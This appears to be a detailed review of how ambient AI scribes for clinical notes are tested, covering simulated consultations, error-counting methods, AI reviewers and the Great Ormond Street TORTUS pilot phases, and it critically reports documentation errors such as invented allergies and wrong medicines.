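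In the last test, the scribe recognised speech affected by cleft palate or vowel disorders almost perfectly, but did much worse with phonological impairment, in which a speaker consistently drops or swaps certain sounds (P < 0.001). Actors with ordinary speech would not have revealed this weakness. The recordings do not show what the scribe would have written in a clinical note, but a clinic that treats patients with phonological impairment has good reason to check this before using it.

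The reassuring results for style and accent are weaker evidence. Neither made a statistically significant difference to the number of errors, but each style was tested in only four consultations. The median number of errors was 3.5 with extraverted patients and 1.5 with conscientious ones. A Mann–Whitney test, a standard method based on ranks, comparing two groups of four would give a P value below 0.05 only if every consultation in one group had more errors than every consultation in the other. A test of this size could easily miss a scribe making twice as many errors with talkative patients.

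The accent results rest on similarly small numbers, with only five of the 70 consultations for each accent in each role, doctor or patient. Notes had slightly more omissions when the doctor had a Chinese or Indian accent (median three for both), but again the differences were not significant. An intelligible synthetic voice reading a corrected script also lacks the hesitations, local words and half-finished sentences of real speakers. People with the same accent also differ from one another. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, errors in details such as a medicine's name and strength varied considerably even between the pharmacists who ran the simulations, though the researchers could not tell whether this came from how the pharmacists spoke, how they showed the boxes or the scribe itself.

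Simulation also lets researchers insert known errors and check whether they reach the notes. For *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, researchers wrote 20 interpreting errors into five scenarios and ran them through two products. More than half of the errors reached the notes, and errors in interpreting the patient did so more often than errors in interpreting the clinician. In a live clinic, a second interpreter would have to check every recording to find such errors, but here the researchers already knew where they were.

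### What the scripts leave out

Real clinical notes draw on records that nobody reads aloud. Neither product in *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties* was connected to the patient's record, and the doctors noticed this. The 16 specialists' 82 ratings averaged 36.2 out of 50. Cardiologists gave the lowest average (32.0) and neurologists the highest, which the paper reports as 42.2 in its text and 41.2 in its table. The neurologists' averages for the ten attributes add up to 41.4, which is closer to the table's figure.

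The differences between specialties were not statistically significant (P = 0.09), but the doctors' comments suggest why they might be real. Neurologists spend much of a visit talking and liked being able to keep eye contact. Cardiologists build their notes around earlier scans and blood tests, and one said that a note based only on the conversation would never be enough. A pilot made up of neurology visits could therefore be misleading about how useful the same tool would be in a cardiology clinic.

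Follow-up visits depend on shared history even more. The doctor and patient may discuss "the new tablets" without naming them, because both know what changed last time. The specialists in the veterans' simulation thought the tools suited new patients better than returning ones. Examination cases test this poorly because the doctor and patient have never met. In Foo and colleagues' study, the GPs received a short brief five minutes before each actor came in.

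Scripted visits also tend to be short and orderly. The longest of Anderson and colleagues' recordings lasted 22 minutes. In live use, other people walk in. Clinicians quoted in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* described drafts that gave a patient their spouse's transplant history, or that included someone else's chemotherapy order because a nurse had come in to ask about it. Ha and colleagues' added interruptions imitate some of this, but they test a scribe only on interruptions the scriptwriter thought of. *Beyond Time Saved* notes that most published evaluations have involved mainly English-speaking patients in straightforward visits, although in countries such as Singapore people routinely switch languages mid-consultation and several relatives may take part.

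An audio recording also misses whatever a doctor sees or feels but does not say. Almost all the Dutch GPs in *Ambient scribe in general practice* said that their scribe failed to summarise the physical examination correctly, and they had to type that part themselves. Anderson and colleagues' recordings, by contrast, included the examination and vital signs in the spoken scenario. Doctors can say their findings aloud, but this changes the visit. One gastroenterologist in the veterans' simulation felt "more robotic than a human" when doing it. A test in which the doctor says every finding aloud shows how the scribe performs for doctors who routinely do so.

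Drafts can also misrepresent which questions were asked. A haematology or cancer specialist in the same simulation complained that a draft recorded "none" for allergies when nobody had asked about them. A cardiologist reported asking about every kind of illicit drug and finding no mention of it in the note. The next doctor might rely on the allergy entry and repeat the drug questions.

Simulated consultations cannot show whether recording makes patients withhold information, because actors have nothing of their own to hide and follow a script. A cardiologist worried that a patient who had recently been in prison might not mention that, or the medical care received there, if a machine was recording. *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* drew on focus groups with eight psychiatrists and four trained simulated patients in Dubai. Such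 actors can describe how it felt to be recorded while playing someone with schizophrenia or severe depression, but they cannot show whether a person with that illness would have mentioned suicidal thoughts. If recording changes what a patient says, a note can match the recording perfectly and still be a poor record of the patient.

Notes are also easier to review in a simulation, where a volunteer can check each one straight away. Biro's team points out that doctors who check their notes after several visits may struggle to remember what is missing.

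Hospital wards add to these difficulties because a ward-round note has to combine what several members of staff say with monitor readings, drug charts and the previous day's plan, much of which nobody says aloud. The intensive-care pilot *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* had only four fresh cases to test this on. Even if four cases were chosen at random and produced no errors, the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate of serious errors would be 53%. A pilot of that size can show that the microphones pick up the team and that the template suits the unit, but not how often a note would get a ventilator setting or an infusion wrong.

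### Harder or easier than a real clinic

For some questions, a simulation is still the better method. In Anderson and colleagues' test, the free product recorded an order for immediate treatment of sepsis as only a possibility. A live study could have found this error only if a patient with sepsis had come in. The simulation put nobody at risk, and the researchers could confirm the error against the recording and a list of what the note should contain. They tested all five products on the same simulated patient, so differences in patients' illness or background noise could not explain why one product did worse than another.

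A scribe that was trained on public recordings could do better in a test that reuses them than it would with a new patient. Ha and colleagues took their recordings from the website of the Canadian family medicine examination, which also supplies transcripts and notes written by doctors. They acknowledge that some of the scribes might have been trained on public clinical audio of this kind.

Scores on the ten-attribute scale show how much the set-up can matter.

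| Simulation | AI notes, points out of 50 | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Draper and colleagues | Median of 45.5 or more for five of seven products | Acted GP visits of about seven minutes |
| Foo and colleagues | Averages of 40 to 45 for four products | Examination cases, a separate microphone for each scribe |
| *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties* | Average of 36.2 for two products | Specialist visits with deliberate difficulties |
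| Reddy's team, as reported by EMJ | Averages of 20.3, 32.8 and 34.8 in three of five cases | Noise in one case and masks in another |

The raters and products also differed, so the table cannot show how much of the spread comes from the scenarios. But people could cite real results on the same scale either to promote AI scribes (the first row) or to try to stop them (the last row).

The lower scores may well be too harsh for ordinary use. The veterans' team in the third row set out to stress-test the technology before deployment, and says that its average was lower than scores from live clinics. The specialists had little time to get used to the tools. One of the two products had technical problems and averaged 33.1, against 38.3 for the other, but when it worked, the doctors often preferred how it organised notes. A hospital that rejected it on its average score alone might have missed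 the better product because of a fixable fault.

Foo and colleagues also ran all four products on their default settings, which is fair for a comparison but may understate what a doctor could get from a template adjusted over several weeks. The lack of access to records has a similar effect, since a connected version might have supplied the earlier scans that the cardiologists missed.

Anderson and colleagues' results could be wrong in either direction. The quiet room and clean recordings made the task easier than it would be in a clinic, but the harm ratings assumed that nobody corrected the draft or checked it against the patient's record, which the researchers describe as close to a worst case. They do not know how well those safeguards work in practice, so nobody can say whether 26.3% is higher or lower than the share of key facts that would be missing or wrong in a signed note.

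Veterans' clinics now use an AI scribe on a far larger scale than any simulation. Becker's Hospital Review reports that their programme, which started in January and February, was on track to record its 400,000th visit by late June. An error that occurs once in 10,000 visits would happen about 40 times in that many visits.

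## The same recordings through competing products

Two pilots can report different error rates because they tested different scribes, used different consultations or counted errors differently. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) removed the difference in consultations by putting the same 142 through three commercial AI scribes. AI models then searched the resulting 565 notes for errors, and 31.3% of the notes had at least one that remained after checking. When the team applied other counting rules to a sample of the same notes, the share with an error ranged from 28% to 97%.

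### Where the consultations came from

Every patient in the study was either played by an actor or volunteer or invented by a scriptwriter. The abstract describes "recorded" British and American consultations, which a reader could easily take to mean real ones.

Fifty-seven of the consultations come from PriMock57 (Papadopoulos Korfiatis, Sarac and colleagues, 2022), the public dataset that Asgari and colleagues also used. Seven clinicians held these consultations remotely with 57 actors over five days. Each actor had a card with a medical history and symptoms. The actors spoke on mobile phones in an office with background noise, and the consultations averaged about nine minutes. Eleven were about heart and circulation problems and only three about mental health.

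Another 45 come from ACI-Bench, a set of 207 American visits. According to *ACI-BENCH* (Yim, Fu and colleagues, 2023), the conversations were originally created for marketing demonstrations. Medical experts wrote some transcripts from experience, and a doctor and a volunteer acted out other visits from a list of symptoms. In some conversations, the doctor gives spoken commands to a virtual assistant.

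Fox and colleagues wrote the other 40 themselves. Thirty contain deliberate traps, which are details that scribes tend to get wrong. One author wrote the remaining ten without knowing about the traps, so that the team could check whether the traps had raised the error rate.

Scribes B and C worked from audio of each consultation. Scribe A worked from a transcript and produced two notes per consultation, using different templates.

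### From 13,678 suspected errors to 618

AI models did nearly all the checking. Claude Opus 5, made by Anthropic, compared every note with its transcript 12 times, checking for a single type of error, such as a wrong dose, in each of 11 passes and for anything else in the twelfth. It flagged 13,678 suspected errors. The same model rated the importance of each, and the team dropped the 7,780 with low ratings.

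The remaining 5,898 suspected errors went to two AI reviewers, Claude Opus 5 again and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with instructions to reject a suspected error if they could reasonably defend the note. The reviewers agreed to reject 4,663 and uphold 423. A third model reviewed the other 812 and upheld 195, bringing the total to 618 upheld errors.

Several passes could find the same mistake, so the 618 include duplicates. The team estimates that they represent about 265 separate errors, though another way of grouping them gives 352 to 529. The duplicates do not affect the headline rate, which is the share of notes with at least one upheld error. That was 177 of the 565 notes, or 31.3% (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%).

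Some of the errors could be dangerous. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but Scribe B recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who relied on that note might withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Scribe C replaced the ibuprofen a patient took for period pain with nifedipine, a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. Scribes B and C described physical examinations in telephone consultations. When a doctor suggested a thumb splint and immediately changed it to a wrist brace, Scribes A and B recorded the splint as fitted.

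Other errors may be due more to the test than to the products, because none of the scribes had access to a patient record. When one patient's name was inaudible, Scribe C called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. A scribe connected to the record would normally have the right name already. If the invented identities and calendar dates are excluded, the share of notes with an upheld error falls to 24.8%. The share for connected scribes could be higher or lower, since a record might also prevent other errors, or introduce new ones if it were out of date.

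The share of notes with an upheld error was 21.3% for Scribe A, 40.4% for Scribe B and 42.3% for Scribe C. Scribe A did not have to recognise speech, so the comparison favours it. If invented identities and dates are left out, Scribe B's share is slightly higher than Scribe C's. The team does not name the products and had no version numbers for them. It collected 121 of the notes in June 2026 and most of the rest in August, so notes from the same scribe may come from different versions. A buyer therefore cannot tell whether any of these results apply to a product now on sale.

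Clinicians checked only 33 of the 618 upheld errors. A physician co-author agreed with 20 out of 21, and an independent clinician agreed with all 12 in a separate sample. With so few cases, the share of upheld errors that were genuine could be as low as about 76%.

The team had also mixed in 13 suspected errors that the AI reviewers had rated important but rejected. The clinicians did not know which these were, and they accepted all 13 as genuine. If the clinicians were right, the AI reviewers were too strict and the 31.3% figure is too low. But the clinicians rejected only one of the 46 items they saw, so they may have tended to agree with any error they were shown. Including some made-up errors would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

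The physician author gave quite different answers in another session, on ten omissions that the AI reviewers had rejected. The physician agreed with the rejection in all eight they felt able to judge. The sample was different, the physician saw only part of the note for most items, and the question was whether the study should have counted the omission.

### Invented cases had fewer errors

The error rate depended heavily on where the consultations came from.

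| Source of the consultations | Notes | Notes with an upheld error |
|---|---|---|
| PriMock57: clinicians and actors | 228 | 43.4% |
| ACI-Bench: written or acted visits | 180 | 28.3% |
| Authors' scenarios with traps | 120 | 18.3% |
| Authors' scenarios written without knowledge of the traps | 37 | 13.5% |

The study's own scenarios had the lowest error rates, even when they contained traps. Across all of these scenarios, 17.2% of notes had an upheld error, well under half the rate for PriMock57. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the gap is about three times its standard error even if each consultation counts as a single observation. The mix of products can't explain the gap either, since nearly every consultation produced two notes from Scribe A and one from each of the other products.

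A team that tests a scribe only on scenarios it has written may overestimate how well the scribe works, because people who write dialogue tend to make speakers state each fact clearly. A clinician and an actor working from a card may interrupt each other, mumble or change their minds.

But the sources differ in other ways that could produce the same pattern. PriMock57 has inaudible names and answers, which left gaps for the scribes to fill with invented details. Its consultations were also remote, so there were more chances to record an examination that could not have happened. Sound quality may matter too. ACI-Bench supplies transcripts, so someone had to create the audio for Scribes B and C, and Fox and colleagues do not explain how. If this was clean synthetic speech, it would be easier to recognise than an actor on a mobile phone in a noisy office. Having actors perform the authors' scenarios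 over the same phones would show how much of the difference comes from the writing.

The overall rate also depends on how many consultations the team took from each source. If each source had supplied a quarter of the notes, the rate would have been 25.9% instead of 31.3%. This study cannot show that real consultations are harder than those in PriMock57, although they may well be, since they are often longer and messier.

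### The same notes under four counting rules

To measure the effect of the counting rule, Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 re-review 115 of the notes, containing 1,295 of the suspected errors, under a more lenient instruction that lowered the threshold for counting an error against the scribes. Under the strict instruction, the model had to reject a suspected error if there was any doubt. Under the lenient one, it upheld anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if the point was minor or arguable.

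| Who reviewed, and how | Suspected errors upheld | Notes with at least one upheld error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, strict, with a third model to settle disagreements | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The first and last rows used the same notes, transcripts and model settings, so almost all of the difference between them comes from the instruction. Neither row gives the true error rate. The strict rule comes closer to counting indisputable errors, while the lenient rule comes closer to counting notes that a careful doctor would want to edit.

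In this sample, replacing one strict AI reviewer with another raised the share of notes with reported errors from 28% to 55%, even though the notes were identical. So if separate pilots of two products reported these rates, the product with the higher rate could still be as good as the other, or better.

A simple conversion between the rules would not fix this, because the choice of rule affects some types of error more than others. The strict panel upheld 4.3% of suspected cases of text under the wrong heading, while the lenient reviewer upheld 88.5%, about 20 times as many. The panel upheld 30.8% of the type of error it upheld most often, so that share could not have been much more than three times as high under the lenient rule. A scribe that often misplaces text would therefore look much better under the strict rule than under the lenient one. The share of suspected errors upheld was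 about 4.5 times as high for the worst scribe as for the best under the strict rule, but only 1.2 times as high under the lenient rule, and Scribes B and C swapped places in the ranking.

The strict rule probably also explains why omissions made up only 23.1% of the upheld errors, compared with more than half in Biro's and Anderson's tests. The reviewers upheld 24.6% of suspected inventions but only 6.1% of suspected omissions. They could check an invention against the transcript, but for an omission they also had to decide what the note should have contained. Another AI model re-examined 40 of the rejected omissions and judged that ten had been rejected because the supposedly missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note. A pilot that requires an allergy to appear under "Allergies" would count some of those ten as errors.

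Error rates from two pilots can therefore be compared only if both use the same rules for which errors matter, where a fact has to appear, and what separates a reasonable inference from an invention. The pilots also need similar reviewers and must count errors per the same unit. Asgari and colleagues counted errors per sentence, which gives a much lower rate than counting them per note.

### Automated checkers and missing facts

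AI checkers can review thousands of notes cheaply, but they are bad at noticing what a note leaves out. In the companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), the same team made 500 pairs of notes, each a corrected note and a copy with one deliberate error. A working checker should score the copy with the error lower, and guessing would get half the pairs right. Eight versions of a typical checker got 79% to 94% right when the error was an added or altered statement, but only 50% to 63% when it was an omission.

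The checkers improved when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method caught 24.6% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of good notes. Another caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. If 150 notes out of 1,000 had an omission, the first version would find about 37, miss 113 and raise 23 false alarms, while the second would find about 55, miss 95 and raise 53. Neither version's cut-off worked well on notes from the three commercial scribes, so a clinic would have to reset it using its own notes.

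A pilot that relies on an AI checker could therefore report few omissions because the checker missed them. The team's main study may have the same weakness. It looked specifically for omissions, but it used an AI model to find them, and nobody knows how many the model missed.

The doctors' notes supplied with public recordings are an imperfect standard for judging AI notes. Fox and colleagues checked 53 such notes from PriMock57 and 45 from ACI-Bench against their transcripts and found at least one significant discrepancy in every note. The averages were 10.7 per note for PriMock57 and 7.1 for ACI-Bench. AI models did this checking too, and missing facts were the most common discrepancy, so some of the notes may just be brief. The average PriMock57 note is about a third as long as the average ACI-Bench note, according to figures from Yim and colleagues. But a test that treats these notes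 as complete could penalise an AI scribe for correctly including something the doctor left out.

### Human rating scales

Using human raters does not guarantee a consistent standard either. Many pilots use the PDQI-9, whose reputation for reliability is stronger than some of the evidence supports. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* describes it as highly reliable, yet drops two of its nine attributes, including "useful", which it found ambiguous. *Natural Language Processing–Enabled and Conventional Data Capture Methods* also calls it reliable, but reports that testing agreement between its own raters was impractical.

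Walker and colleagues tested this in 2017 on 220 emergency department notes, each rated twice. Fox and colleagues report that the correlation between the ratings was 0.07, where 1 is a perfect relationship and 0 is none. Correlations can be low when all the notes are of similar quality, because there are few real differences for raters to agree on. Even so, one rating was almost no help in predicting the other. This fits with the wide gaps between raters in Foo and colleagues' study.

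Some pilots cannot detect such disagreement. In *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, Kernberg, Gold and Mohan (2024) had one member of their own team score the notes for all 14 cases, so the results could not show whether that person was unusually generous.

The scale also varies between studies. Kernberg's team used the original nine attributes, while *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation* uses eight and reports an average of 4.3 out of 5. *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties* uses ten, and its ratings varied widely (standard deviation 10.9 points). A total of 36 is 80% of the maximum on the original scale but 72% on the ten-attribute version.

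### Vendors that test their own products

Companies that evaluate their own scribes can choose a counting rule that suits them. Fox and colleagues describe one vendor that reported capturing 90.2% of relevant information but counted omissions only if they were major or critical. In another vendor's study, the share of notes flagged for hallucinations fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when the researchers accepted reasonable clinical inferences as supported. There are good arguments for accepting such inferences, but a buyer who saw only the 9.1% figure could not know how much it depended on that choice.

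A third vendor reported that its automated checker found errors in 24.4% of a set of AI notes, whereas clinicians working without help found errors in 6.2% of the same notes. Either the checker raised many false alarms or the clinicians missed most of the errors, and asking more clinicians may not settle which. In a related study, ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors were genuine and agreed only modestly (0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

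Vendors sometimes publish unflattering results. Palm and colleagues (2025), who all have ties to the company whose scribe they tested, reported hallucinations in 31% of its notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. The 31% is not directly comparable with Fox and colleagues' almost identical headline rate, because it comes from a single yes-or-no question about hallucinations, while the headline rate covers many types of error. The comparison with physicians is more useful because both sets of notes were judged on the same question. Fox and colleagues' main study included no clinician-written notes, so it cannot show whether the three scribes did better or worse than doctors would have.

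Fox and colleagues do not sell scribes, but they work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI and could benefit if buyers decide that scribes need more testing. They say they used none of Composo's commercial products to measure errors. They have published their instructions to the AI models and all 618 upheld errors, with quotations from the transcripts. Other researchers can therefore repeat the method on a scribe of their choice, but they cannot recheck the results for these three because the team withheld the notes and the products' names.

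## One tool followed from actors to real clinics

Most teams that test an AI scribe on actors stop there, so nobody learns whether their results would have held with patients. But starting in 2023, Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, tested a scribe called TORTUS, made by a British start-up, first with actors, then in its own outpatient clinics and then at other NHS sites in London. Notes written with the scribe scored far higher for quality than ordinary ones in the simulation, but the team found no consistent improvement in the hospital's live clinics.

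Great Ormond Street Hospital's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes phases modelled on drug trials, in which researchers expose more people to a treatment as they learn more about it. Phase 1 used a basic version of the software in a test environment, without patients. The table compares the next three phases.

| Phase | Cases | Setting | Outcomes | Result with the scribe |
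|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48 planned consultations, 8 clinicians | Simulated clinic with actors | Document quality, consultation length, workload, experience | Notes rated good or very good rose from 43% to 100%; consultations 26.3% shorter |
| 3 | 98 families, 11 clinicians | Great Ormond Street outpatient clinics | Document quality, consultation length, share of time on direct care, experience | No consistent gain in quality; length unchanged; direct care rose from 71% to 80% of the visit |
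| 4 | 17,452 encounters, 1,068 of them observed | Nine sites, including hospitals, a GP practice and the ambulance service | Consultation length, share of time on direct care, workload, experience | Consultations 8% shorter; direct care rose from 70% to 86.5%; document quality not scored |

The phases were less separate than the comparison with drug trials suggests. Phase 4 began collecting data in May 2024. Six months later, Great Ormond Street Hospital's *GOSH pilots AI tool to give clinicians more quality-time with patients* (2024) announced the expansion across London, saying that it followed early success but that the results from the hospital's live clinics had yet to be evaluated. Some lessons from those clinics did reach Phase 4, including the need for more personal training and better templates.

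### A day with actors

Balloch and colleagues ran the simulated clinic in a single day. Each of the eight clinicians was due to see three pairs of actors, each playing a parent and child, while using the hospital's usual record system. After ten minutes of training, the clinicians were to see the same pairs again using TORTUS, with new patient stories. They had 20 minutes to hold each consultation and finish a note and a letter. Two other clinicians then agreed a SAIL score for each document, without being told which ones were written using TORTUS.

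The percentages for notes are consistent with 10 of 23 ordinary notes and all 20 of the AI-assisted notes that reached the assessors. Another four AI-assisted notes didn't reach them, one because of a technical failure and three because nobody saved them to the record properly. Counting those missing notes as bad would lower the scribe's 100% to 83%. The share of letters rated good or very good rose from 29% to 70% with the scribe. Clinicians didn't have time to finish six of the ordinary letters and, judging by the percentages, the assessors scored only the finished ones.

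The reduction in consultation length was measured in 42 consultations by seven clinicians. It averaged 193 seconds, which implies a fall from about 12 minutes to nine. Time spent talking to the family barely changed, so most of the reduction came from other tasks, such as typing.

All the clinicians did their ordinary consultations first. By the time they used TORTUS, they had already practised with the actors, the mock records and the time limit, which could account for some of the improvement. Having half of them start with the scribe would have dealt with this problem.

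In other ways, the test was demanding. Three consultations ran at once in an open room, and some speakers had Danish, French or North American accents. According to the hospital's 2024 announcement, the actors also tried to trick the scribe by giving incorrect information and talking about X-Men superheroes. Balloch and colleagues confirm that the superheroes did not appear in the notes.

They also report no clinically significant errors in the simulation. But the assessors had no transcripts, so they could not tell whether a plausible statement was invented or a missing fact had been mentioned. The clinicians themselves had noticed occasional additions and omissions.

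A separate check during development did compare notes with transcripts. Two of 19 notes from the PriMock consultations, about one in ten, contained a major hallucination. Balloch and colleagues report the rate as 0.21% because they divide by the total number of clinical details, roughly 50 per note. After the team made changes, a repeat test found no major hallucinations. If that test also used 19 notes, the zero-event formula gives an upper limit of about 15% of notes.

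### Why the quality scores did not hold up

Phase 3 took place in live clinics over three months. Observers watched each clinician work without the scribe and then with it. Consultations averaged 20 minutes either way, and the time taken to produce letters was also about the same. Some clinicians praised the scribe, while others were frustrated by its difficulty with complex medical details and non-Western names. Testing the accents that Balloch and colleagues list from the simulation would not have revealed the problem with names.

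Great Ormond Street Hospital gives no document scores for this phase and reports only that quality did not consistently improve. It considers that result unsurprising because clinicians checked every letter before sending it, whether or not the scribe had drafted it. That cannot be the whole explanation, since clinicians in the simulation also had instructions to review and edit the scribe's drafts.

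The time limit may matter more. In the simulation, clinicians without the scribe had to write a note and a letter before their 20 minutes ran out. In ordinary practice they can finish later, and one clinician in Phase 4 normally took about three weeks to complete a clinic's letters. The simulation may have made documents written without the scribe look worse than they are in ordinary practice. It could also have exaggerated the time the scribe saved, because clinicians had to do work during the appointment that they would normally do afterwards.

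The scoring is another possible reason. Agreement between raters in Phase 3 was very poor, which could have hidden a real improvement, so the result does not prove that the scribe made no difference to quality. The poor agreement also casts doubt on the simulation's scores, because its two assessors settled on a joint score that hid any disagreement between them. Random disagreement would be unlikely to produce a jump from 43% to 100%, but a shared preference for tidy, well-structured notes might. The assessors may also have guessed which notes were AI-assisted. The hospital had this concern about Phase 3, and some clinicians in Phase 4 found the scribe's letters "too AI-like".

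Differences in the software and the clinicians could also have affected the results. The company kept developing TORTUS between phases, although we would normally expect newer versions to do better. The study team chose the eight clinicians in the simulation for their range of specialties and their use of technology, and other clinicians might have benefited less from the scribe. Running the simulation's scripts again with the Phase 3 version would have shown how much of the difference came from the software.

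### What did carry over

In the simulation, all the clinicians said they could give patients their full attention with TORTUS, compared with 66% without it. The proportion also rose in Phase 3, and attention improved significantly in Phase 4 among the 122 clinicians who completed surveys before and after. Perceived workload fell on five of six measures in both the simulation and Phase 4.

The observers' timings support this. Direct care means time the clinician spends talking to, listening to or examining the patient without doing anything else. After adjusting for factors such as appointment type and the presence of an interpreter, the Phase 4 team estimated that the scribe raised the share of the visit spent on direct care by 14.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 13.6 to 15.7). This result may have carried over because it depends less on what is wrong with the patient. A clinician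 who stops typing can give the patient more attention in almost any consultation, even if the note needs a lot of correction.

Digital Health's *Major NHS AI-scribe trial shows ‘transformative’ patient benefits* reported this as a 23.5% increase in direct interaction time, but that figure is the relative increase in the share of the visit spent in direct interaction, from 70% to 86.5%. Visits also got shorter, so the minutes of interaction rose by less. Multiplying the median share by the median visit length gives about 12.9 minutes before and 14.6 after, an increase of around 13%.

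Phase 4 had no randomised control group. Clinicians volunteered, worked without the scribe first and knew that someone was timing them, and the observers knew when the scribe was on. The main analysis included 104 of the 120 clinicians who started at the five observed sites, leaving out those who dropped out or recorded too few consultations. These weaknesses probably do not explain the large change in direct care, but they could explain more of the smaller change in consultation length. The median consultation fell from 18.4 minutes to 16.9, and the average reduction per clinician was 5.9% (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 9.6%).

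The consultation timings also leave out any work done after the patient left, including late corrections to the draft. Clinicians were more satisfied with the time they spent reviewing notes when they used the scribe, so the time saving may be real. But their comments were mixed, and some said that editing cancelled out the saving.

After the simulation, the clinicians complained about additions and omissions, overly formal letters and the need to customise the scribe for each department. All of these complaints carried over to Phase 4 as well. Anyone planning the live phases would have learned more from them than from the quality scores.

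### What 17,452 encounters show about safety

Observers were present for only 1,068 of the encounters, or 6%, so the total makes the safety test look larger than it was. Ten clinicians at one general practice supplied another 7,727, or 44%. That practice took part twice, first with observers and then without, and counts as two of the nine sites.

The hospital chose its sample size to detect a change in direct care. The outcomes did not include errors in the notes or harm to patients, and the results include no count of either. Drug trials, by contrast, record adverse events in every phase that involves people. After raters agreed poorly in Phase 3, the team stopped scoring documents and asked clinicians for their opinions instead.

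The one exception was the ambulance service's telephone assessment team, which already scored the quality of its records. The average score was 98.5% for the 11 pilot users of the scribe and 98.2% for their colleagues. The two groups may have differed in other ways, and the hospital's report does not explain what the score covers.

The report's survey results show no significant difference in clinicians' satisfaction with the accuracy of either notes or letters, although its summary says that satisfaction increased. Satisfaction is also a weak measure of accuracy, since a clinician who misses an error has no reason to be unhappy about it.

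Interviews with 55 clinicians are more informative about what can go wrong. The clinicians described invented diagnoses, symptoms or treatments attributed to the wrong person, and trouble getting the scribe to record that a symptom was absent. One letter named the mother instead of the father. An emergency department clinician found that the scribe mixed up how often a child had vomited and would "just pluck a number". An ambulance clinician said the software sometimes logged out and lost what it had recorded. But another clinician said the scribe had captured details about a patient's drugs that the clinician had forgotten.

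Great Ormond Street Hospital calls hallucinations rare, but this is an impression from the interviews. If serious hallucinations occurred in 1 in 1,000 encounters, there would have been about 17 in Phase 4, or about 175 if they occurred in 1 in 100. Either total, spread over nearly 200 clinicians, could seem rare to the people involved.

If reviewers had checked all 17,452 signed notes against recordings and found no serious errors, the upper limit on their rate would have been about 1 in 5,800, before allowing for many notes coming from the same clinicians. That limit depends on how many notes reviewers check, so using the scribe more often does not reduce it. Measuring harm would also have required following patients after their appointments.

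Phase 4 provides better evidence about generalisability because it covered very different kinds of care. Emergency clinicians saw 13.4% more patients per shift with the scribe, while ambulance crews saw 0.7% fewer. Clinicians found the scribe most reliable in calm, structured consultations and less reliable in emergencies or mental health crises. One clinician found that it worked brilliantly in a straightforward clinic, then missed so much in a complex one that it was "positively unhelpful". Sites that joined after the team had improved the training and templates seem to have had fewer problems. The company also gave each new site its latest version and kept that version fixed while the site took part, so version changes may partly explain the differences between sites.

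The widely reported estimate of £834 million a year in national savings extrapolates from 24 clinicians in just one of these settings, an emergency department, to all 11,055 emergency doctors in England. It assumes that they could use 80% of the time saved to see more patients. The economists who built the model warn that the findings may not apply elsewhere.

### The vendor's role and what followed

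The hospital and the company worked as partners throughout. TORTUS says on its website, in a single sentence, that it "co-ran" the evaluation and that the evaluation was independent. Outside economists did analyse the emergency department data, but the hospital commissioned them. The Phase 2 paper's first and last authors are the company's chief of staff and chief executive, according to the hospital's report, yet the paper declares no conflicts of interest. Working closely with the hospital let the company fix problems as clinicians reported them, but it also meant that people with a stake in the product helped to evaluate it.

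The programme also produced the NHS T.E.S.T. framework (Technology Evaluation Safety Test), which is meant to help NHS organisations decide which technologies are ready for wide use. One part checks a product against standards in seven areas, including cybersecurity, bias and clinical safety. The other scores its benefits in 12 areas. To earn the top "Gold" certificate, a product needs strong evidence, such as randomised trials, large studies or "well-powered NHS pilots". That last category needs a closer definition, because Phase 4 had enough clinicians to detect a change in how they spent their time but did not count errors.

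Great Ormond Street Hospital made the scribe available across its outpatient clinics in October 2025. The hospital's *Implementing AI-Scribing into outpatient clinics to enhance care and reduce burnout* (2025) cites a successful trial with over 17,000 patient interactions. The findings also informed NHS England's national guidance.

Patient Safety Learning's *Effects of an ambient AI scribe used to document patient encounters* (2026) summarises a before-and-after study of an AI scribe in several hospitals, published in September 2026. The study's title and stated aims do not name the product, so it is unclear whether the study belongs to the TORTUS programme. It assessed documentation time, the experience of clinicians and patients, and note quality, which Phase 4 had dropped. It found that the scribe reduced the burden of documentation. Its stated aims do not include measuring harm to patients,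 and a before-and-after design cannot rule out the effects of other changes at the hospitals during the study.

Peek, Woodward and colleagues (2026), in *Does ambient voice technology in healthcare really save time?*, want future evaluations to use controlled designs and to measure error rates and patient outcomes. The next large NHS evaluation, described by Morris, Shand and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluation of Ambient Voice Technology in the National Health Service in England*, will study productivity, costs and staff experience at four NHS trusts using several products, with results due in February 2027. It will not measure the accuracy of the notes, and the paper lists documentation quality and patients' experience as priorities for later research.

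## Errors found in live clinical use

Great Ormond Street Hospital stopped scoring documents before its largest phase, so nobody knows how many of those 17,452 encounters produced a faulty note. Other organisations have asked clinicians to look for errors in drafts about their own patients. In the most detailed of these counts, doctors reported at least one error in about a third of drafts and a potentially serious error in about 5%. The patients were real, but the counts include only errors that clinicians noticed.

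### Doctors marking their own drafts

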